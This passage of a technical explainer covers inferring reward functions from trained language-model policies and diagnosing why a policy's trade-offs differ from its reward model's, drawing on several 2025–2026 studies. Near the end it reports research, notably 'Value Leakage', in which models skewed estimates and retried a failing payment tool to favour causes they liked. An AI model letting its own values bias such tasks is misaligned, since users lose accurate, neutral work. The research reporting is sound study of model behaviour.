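The choice of pairs also made the task easier. Every pair set a non-toxic text against a toxic one, so the researchers had already chosen which attribute the method would detect. If PPO had also made the policy terser or colder, the inferred reward might have missed that change or conflated it with toxicity. The failed run shows that the policy's behaviour mattered too, since the method couldn't infer a useful reward from a policy that had barely changed.

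The new policies were about as toxic as the originals. On one benchmark, the smaller model's probability of toxic output was 6.2% under the new policy and 6.7% under the original. For the larger model, the figures were 22.3% and 22.2%. The larger model's result is weak evidence, because the original training had only lowered its probability from 23.7%.

### Candidate sets in IR³

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to score answers, without choosing the attribute in advance. For each prompt, the candidates are one answer from the policy and four from the reference model, and the network learns to give the policy's answer the highest score.

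These scores estimate the reward because the reference model's probabilities cancel. If the policy wrote answer i, the probability of the whole set is

π(y_i) × Π π_ref(y_j), with the product over the other answers.

For an optimal policy, π(y_i) equals π_ref(y_i) exp(r(y_i)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this gives

[ exp(r(y_i)/β) / Z ] × Π π_ref(y_k), with the product now over all the answers.

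Neither Z nor the product depends on which answer the policy wrote. When Bayes' theorem turns these probabilities into the chance that the policy wrote answer i, both cancel:

P(policy wrote y_i | set) = exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ exp(r(y_k)/β).

In the drinks example, the reference model suggests coffee with probability 0.2 and tea with probability 0.8, while the optimal policy suggests them with probabilities 0.27 and 0.73. Suppose a set contains one coffee suggestion and one tea suggestion, one written by each model. The odds that the policy wrote "coffee" are (0.27 × 0.8) / (0.73 × 0.2) ≈ 1.5. These are the odds implied by the reward's 0.6 preference for coffee, because the reference model's strong preference for tea cancels out.

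The method needs only samples of text, so it works for models whose probabilities aren't available. An analyst with access to both models' probabilities can calculate the same quantity from the change in log-odds.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five known reward models and a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as the reference model. The table shows how well each inferred reward matched the true one, and how often GPT-4 rated a policy trained on the inferred reward above the original policy. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 rated the two policies equally good overall.

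| True reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked alike | Win rate of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The paper's introduction claims a correlation of at least 0.89 for every reward model, but 0.89 is the highest rank correlation in its detailed results. Recovery was worst for ArmoRM, whose gate weights change with the prompt, though the paper doesn't test whether this is why. Cutting the data from 50,000 sets of answers to 5,000 lowered the rank correlation from 0.89 to 0.79.

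In a comparison of several methods, training on the inferred reward removed only about half of the KL divergence from the original policy, reducing it from 0.046 for the reference model to 0.024 for the new policy. This is less impressive than the win rates, which suggest almost perfect recovery. GPT-4 can judge two policies equally good even when they assign quite different probabilities to the same answers, and attribute weights depend on those probabilities.

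### Several rewards for one policy

Even unlimited data would not fully reveal the true reward, because different rewards can produce the same policy, a problem known as non-identifiability. Beigi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, candidate sets determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. This constant cancels in every reward margin, so it doesn't affect attribute weights. An analyst who doesn't know β also can't determine the reward's scale, but can still recover the trade-off ratio.

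A wrong reference model causes a more serious error, because it changes the ratio of the inferred weights. In the two-attribute example at β = 0.5, answers from the right reference model give inferred weights of 4.0 and 1.0, a ratio of 4. Answers from a model that ignored both attributes would give the policy's own weights, 4.4 and 2.2, a ratio of 2. Each inferred reward fits the policy perfectly when combined with the reference model used to infer it.

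The margin method of Joselowitz and colleagues does not determine the ratio of the attribute weights, even with the right reference model, because it only requires the policy's answers to score higher than the reference model's. Suppose the policy's answers are on average one level more accurate and a quarter of a level warmer. With weights of 2.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for warmth, they score 2.125 points higher on average. With weights of 2.0 and −0.5, they still score 1.875 points higher, so a reward that penalises warmth could also meet the requirement.

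Joselowitz and colleagues found this kind of variation when they kept the inferred reward from each of 60 training epochs for the smaller model. Eight of these rewards classified toxicity about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly gave high scores to harmless text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task, but it is a drawback for an analyst who wants to know which reward shaped the policy.

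### What a high correlation says about individual weights

When an inferred reward agrees closely with the true one, its weights on the most influential attributes are roughly right, but smaller weights can be badly wrong. For example, a true reward might have weights of 2.0 on accuracy and 0.5 on warmth, while the inferred reward has weights of 2.0 and −0.5. If the two attributes vary independently and by the same amount, the scores have a correlation of 0.88. That is close to the average Pearson correlation that Beigi and colleagues report, yet the inferred reward penalises warmth. The mistake changes the winner only between equally accurate drafts, where the inferred reward always scores the colder one higher.

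Agreement also depends on which answers the researchers score. If the warm replies in the sample are always longer, a reward for warmth and a reward for length can produce the same scores. The two rewards would score a short, warm reply differently, but the sample contains none.

Beigi and colleagues then divide the inferred reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another network's internal activity using a few active features at a time. In a test of bias towards long answers, they find 22 suspect features related to wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and padding. Each feature's coefficient resembles an attribute weight, but it describes only the inferred reward. The paper compares the inferred reward with the true rewards only by total score, so a true reward could weight the same features differently and still correlate highly with the inferred one.

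Running the same conjoint design on the true reward, the inferred reward, the policy and the reference model would test the individual weights. The inferred weights should equal the policy's weights minus the reference model's. If they don't, the inference has failed. If they do, but the ratio between them differs from the ratio between the true reward's weights, the inferred weights correctly describe how the policy changed, but the policy did not change as the formula predicts for the true reward.

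## Finding the cause of a mismatch

If the policy's trade-off ratio differs from the reward model's, the changes in the policy's weights from the reference model's already narrow down the cause. The table shows three invented policies, all with β = 2. The reference model's weights are 0.4 on accuracy and 1.2 on warmth, and the reward model's are 2.0 and 0.5.

| Policy | Accuracy weight | Warmth weight | Ratio | Change from reference |
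|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.4 | 1.45 | 0.97 | 1.0 and 0.25 |
| Y | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.48 | 0.2 and 0.05 |
| Z | 1.4 | 2.45 | 0.57 | 1.0 and 1.25 |

All three ratios are far below the reward model's 4. Policy X changed exactly as the formula predicts, so its mismatch comes entirely from the reference model. Policy Y changed in the right proportion but only a fifth as much as predicted. Policy Z gained 1.0 more on warmth than this reward can explain.

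Real cases are noisier than this, and several causes can act at once. It makes sense to start with tests that only need more prompts, then score saved checkpoints, and leave new training runs until last.

### Wording and system prompts

A mismatch that comes from noise or prompt format changes size when the analyst refits the weights on new tasks or in other wordings.

System prompts are almost as easy to test. A developer may begin every conversation with instructions, such as a request to be friendly, that were not in the reward model's training data. The analyst can run the tasks with and without these instructions. If the extra warmth disappears without them, the system prompt caused it, not the trained weights.

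### Weights kept from the reference model

For policy X, the task-by-task regression gives a = 1 and b = 0.5, as predicted, so the search can stop unless the reference model and reward model have proportional attribute weights, perhaps because they share a base model. In that case, the regression can't separate their effects, and only a training run with a different base model will help.

In DPO, the reference model also affects how strongly each pair of answers updates the policy. The update is proportional to σ(−β × change), where "change" is how far the policy has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer above the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer log-odds of −30 and β is 0.1. Once training has raised this to −10, the σ term has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, although the policy still strongly favours the rejected answer. *Mitigating Mismatch within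 Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this premature satisfaction.

If annotators choose the preferred answer 88% of the time, the DPO optimum requires a rise of 20, so a rise of that size isn't necessarily a failure of training.

### Reward differences too small to drive learning

Policy Y moved in the right direction but stopped early, possibly because the reward model gave similar scores to most of its answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's answers to a prompt.

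With two possible answers, the reward variance is p(1 − p) × margin², where p is the probability of answer A. In the flu example, the reference model chooses A 31% of the time and the margin is 1.5, so the variance is 0.48. If the reference model chose A 0.1% of the time, the same margin would give a variance of 0.002. The formula for the optimal policy gives the same rise in log-odds in both cases, 0.75 at β = 2. But in the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the log-odds initially rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) × margin, so they rise over 200 times more slowly when A is the rare answer.

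Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. Making the variance a thousand times smaller therefore makes the lower bound on that time ten times larger. The bound doesn't depend on how the answers are ranked, so training can be very slow even with a reward model that puts every pair in the right order, if their scores barely differ.

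Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, after putting the scores on a common scale. ArmoRM served as the ground truth. Five reward models learned from ArmoRM's preferences, and a sixth was ArmoRM with the gaps between scores compressed and the order preserved. The compressed version therefore ranked every pair correctly, but its reward variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. Training with it raised the ground truth reward significantly more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly.

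In the experiment, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in training reward after one pass over the data. The experiment used a handful of reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so the correlation probably overstates how well variance predicts learning in general.

ArmoRM had a variance of 0.256 in this experiment, lower than any of the five models trained to imitate it. Low variance is a possible explanation for the PPO runs of Murthy and colleagues, which used ArmoRM and left the policies' weights further apart than the formula predicts, though their policies and prompts were different. A simple check is to sample several answers to each training prompt, score them and calculate the variance.

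The theorem concerns the total reward, but the idea extends to single attributes. If nearly all of a policy's answers are equally warm, warmth adds almost nothing to the reward variance, even if the reward model gives it a large weight. Training could then move the policy's accuracy weight toward the reward model's but leave the policy's warmth weight unchanged.

### Saved checkpoints and different values of β

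Checkpoints show whether policy Y was still learning when training ended. Consider again the idealised update that moves every answer's log-probability by a small step η, this time with the KL penalty included. After t updates, the coefficient on the reward margin is

b = (1/β) × [ 1 − (1 − ηβ)^t ].

With β = 2 and η = 0.02, b is 0.28 after 20 updates and 0.49 after 100, close to its limit of 0.5. The analyst can fit the regression at each checkpoint and plot b. If b is 0.1 at the end and still rising, training stopped too soon. If b has levelled off at 0.1, longer training wouldn't help. In that case, the developer may have rescaled the scores, making the effective β 10, or the policy may have learned the reward on its training prompts without applying it to the choice tasks.

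Training new runs with different values of β takes more compute but gives a similar test. If halving β doubles b, the penalty is limiting the policy. If b hardly changes, the limit comes from the length of training or the range of answers the policy writes.

Some recipes, such as the one in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026), don't penalize divergence from the initial model, so they have no β to vary. The analyst can vary the number of training steps instead.

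### Choice prompts unlike the training prompts

Policy Y could also have these weights because it learned the reward well on ordinary conversations but carried little of it over to lettered choices. In that case, b would be about 0.5 on prompts from the training set and 0.1 on the choice tasks, whereas low reward variance would keep b small on both. To tell the two explanations apart, the analyst can write drafts for some of the training prompts, using the same attribute levels as in the choice tasks, and compare the drafts' log-probabilities.

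*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) gives direct evidence that learned preferences can depend on the format of training. It trained copies of Qwen3.5-2B under six harnesses, the software layers that connect a model to its task. It then scored every copy on the same set of decisions and measured how far its preferences between actions were from the optimum for each harness. For all six harnesses, the copy trained under that harness was closest to the optimum. The study used a small model on agent tasks, and the difference between a lettered choice and a chat may be larger or smaller than the difference between two harnesses. Still, it would be risky to assume that a weight measured in one format applies in another.

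### Further rewards and later training

Something other than the known reward must have caused Policy Z's extra warmth. If the developer used other signals and their scores are available, the analyst can add each signal's margin to the regression as another column. Without those scores, the analyst can still regress the errors on the attributes to see which attributes the unknown signal affects.

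The extra signal may be small. When the main reward scores two answers equally, any other reward determines which is favored, and a low β amplifies that reward's effect. At β = 0.01, a bonus of 0.05 for the shorter answer adds 5.0 to its log-odds. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes such a tie-breaker, a length penalty that made a reasoning model closely match the token count requested in the prompt. It also finds that policies trained on several rewards are sensitive to the mix of training data.

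Without a second reward or a KL penalty, the optimal policy produces only answers with the highest reward, as *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) also shows. The objective doesn't determine how the policy divides probability among tied answers. If an automatic check gives every correct solution a score of 1, warm and cold correct solutions get the same reward, so the policy's weight on warmth will depend on where it started and on chance during training.

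The reward model may also have changed during the run. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward model that best fits people's preferences depends on which answers it judges, so the best fit shifts as the policy changes. A developer who retrains the reward model for this reason will have used several versions and may release only the last.

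Comparing checkpoints separates these causes from the effects of later training. If policy Z already gave warmth extra weight at the end of the reinforcement learning stage, the cause lies within that stage. If the extra weight appears only in the released model, a later stage added it, and this reward model is the wrong comparison for that part of the weight.

### Reweighting the reference model's answers

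Comparing pairs of drafts doesn't show how ideal training would change the replies a policy writes freely, but the analyst can estimate this without training anything. The method follows from the formula for the optimal policy: sample answers from the reference model, score them with the reward model, and weight each one by exp(r/β).

Suppose the reference model writes 100 replies to the flu message. For simplicity, each reply is either accurate or not and either warm or not, and these two attributes determine its score. At β = 2:

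| Reply | Reference replies | Score | exp(r/β) | Reweighted share | Policy Y | Policy Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 0 | 1.00 | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Accurate only | 14 | 2.0 | 2.72 | 15% | 14% | 6% |
| Warm only | 31 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 16% | 28% | 18% |
| Both | 46 | 2.5 | 3.49 | 65% | 50% | 74% |

For example, the 46 replies with both attributes count as 46 × 3.49 ≈ 161, out of a total of 247, which is 65%.

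The reference model's replies are accurate 60% of the time, and ideal training would raise this to 80%. Policy Y reaches only 64%, so its training fell short. Policy Z reaches 80%, but 92% of its replies are warm, compared with 81% under ideal training, so something else added warmth. Policy X would match the reweighted column, so its mismatch with the reward model would be what ideal training produces from this reference model.

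Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used this method on 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, as an idealised form of training with a KL penalty. Their β is the inverse of the one used here. They leave policy training to future work, so their results don't show how closely PPO comes to the reweighted answers.

The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small. At β = 0.1, a reply that scores 0.5 points more than another counts 148 times as much, so a few replies can determine the result. Reweighting also can't add replies that the reference model never generated, so if the highest-scoring replies are missing from the sample, the estimate will understate how far ideal training would go.

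### Whether the mismatch affects behaviour

A mismatch found in choice tasks may not affect a model's behavior elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the preferences language models show in paired choices also motivate them. Seven models first chose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or enacting different policies. Preferences fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

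The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low if the model's text won. Three other language models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcome. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7 to 53.6%. The win rate didn't rise with larger differences in preference either.

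The judges could detect differences in quality. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, its text won 76.8% of the time. When the prompt called the model "world-class" rather than "skilled", its text won 61.2% of the time. Texts written for a clearly harmful cause won 40.5% of the time against texts with no sponsor. The null result is therefore fairly convincing for these tasks, though Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models.

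Other studies do find effects on behaviour, mostly where the task involves choosing. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute measured how five models ranked 72 entities. The rankings closely predicted which entity a model would advise a user to donate to, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and models refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low. But when a correct answer to a reading question would earn an entity a donation, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no significant effect. The researchers found no sign of an effect on complex agent tasks.

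Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that values can also influence tasks where they should play no part. When asked to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, most models gave different numbers depending on whether an estimate above or below a threshold would send money to a good cause. In an exploratory test, three models tried to send money with a tool that always failed. The more a model said it liked a recipient, the more often it tried, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.62. Zhou and Ackerman may have found no such effect because a better essay only improves the chance of winning a contest, whereas a retry or a higher estimate brings about the outcome directly.

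These results suggest that a mismatch on option attributes, such as price or lives saved, matters most for advice and for decisions a model makes on a user's behalf. They apply less to answer attributes such as warmth, because a policy's weight on warmth can appear in every reply it writes, even without an incentive.

A good test uses cases where the two sets of weights predict opposite choices. Suppose draft A is one level more accurate than draft B but two levels less warm. Policy X's weights give A log-odds of 1.4 − 2.9 = −1.5, or an 18% chance of being chosen, while the reward model's weights give 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, or 73%. The analyst could have the policy manage a clinic's inbox, with both drafts available as templates, and count how often it sends A. If it sends A about 18% of the time, the mismatch carries over to realistic work. If the rate is nearer 73%, the lettered choices misrepresented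 how the policy weighs accuracy and warmth in that work.

It may be better still to estimate the weights from realistic tasks. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play three games in which a model's own payoff conflicted with the group's and the environment's. Preferences measured by 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game kept some predictive value in the others. Their fits also account for short-sighted planning and random errors, whose effects an ordinary logit would include in the weights.

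### When the reward model is unpublished

Developers' public accounts rarely identify the cause of a mismatch. Neither OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update nor Google DeepMind's 2026 comparison of Gemini's training stages shows how strongly the rewards favoured particular attributes. Some developers also publish the values they intend their models to have. Betley and colleagues mention Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which covers how the model should relate to the company and pursue moral values. Such a document is evidence of what a developer wanted to reward, but it can't replace reward scores, because a reward model trained to follow it may still weigh accuracy against warmth in a way nobody intended.

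If the parameters of the policy and its reference model are both public, outsiders can use the rearrangement of Han and colleagues to infer a reward from the change in log-odds between the two models. This inferred reward describes the combined effect of all changes between the two checkpoints, but it can't show whether the policy followed its actual reward. If only the final policy is available, outsiders can measure its attribute weights but can't explain them.

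If a policy's own reward model is unavailable, a public one used in its place can't show whether the policy learned or ignored its own reward, how large its residual weights are, what β the developer used, or what would happen if the developer changed the reward. Suppose the true reward has weights of 2.0 and 0.5, and the public model has weights of 2.0 and 2.0, where the second weight is for warmth. Policy X followed its reward perfectly, but an analyst using the public model would expect a much larger gain in warmth and wrongly conclude that training had failed to teach it.

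A high benchmark score doesn't make a substitute reward model safe either. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several starting policies, and which model raised the ground truth reward the most depended on the starting policy. In the PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues, the reward models with the best benchmark scores were not the best for training.

A substitute reward model can show whether a policy's priorities resemble those of reward models in common use. If a dozen public reward models built on different base models all penalise flattery and a policy favours it, that deserves attention, whatever the cause. To study causes, outsiders can train an open model with a public reward model. They then know the reward, the reference model and β, and can save every checkpoint, although the results may not apply to a commercial model.

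The table lists the causes roughly in the order in which they are cheapest to test.

| Cause | Pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or wording | The gap changes across wordings or new samples | Refit on new tasks and equivalent wordings |
| System prompt | The gap disappears without the prompt | Run the tasks with and without it |
| Weights kept from the reference model | a is near 1 and b near 1/β | Subtract the reference weights; swap the base model if reference and reward weights are proportional |
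| Small reward differences | Changes have the right proportions but are too small, and b is still rising at the end | Calculate the reward variance; score checkpoints; vary β or the number of steps |
| Unfamiliar choice prompts | Changes are as predicted on training prompts but not on choice tasks | Repeat the design on training prompts |
| Further rewards | Unexplained changes in particular attributes during reinforcement learning | Add the other signals' margins to the regression; compare with reweighted reference answers |
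| Later training | Weights are as predicted after reinforcement learning and change afterwards | Score the checkpoints before and after each later stage |
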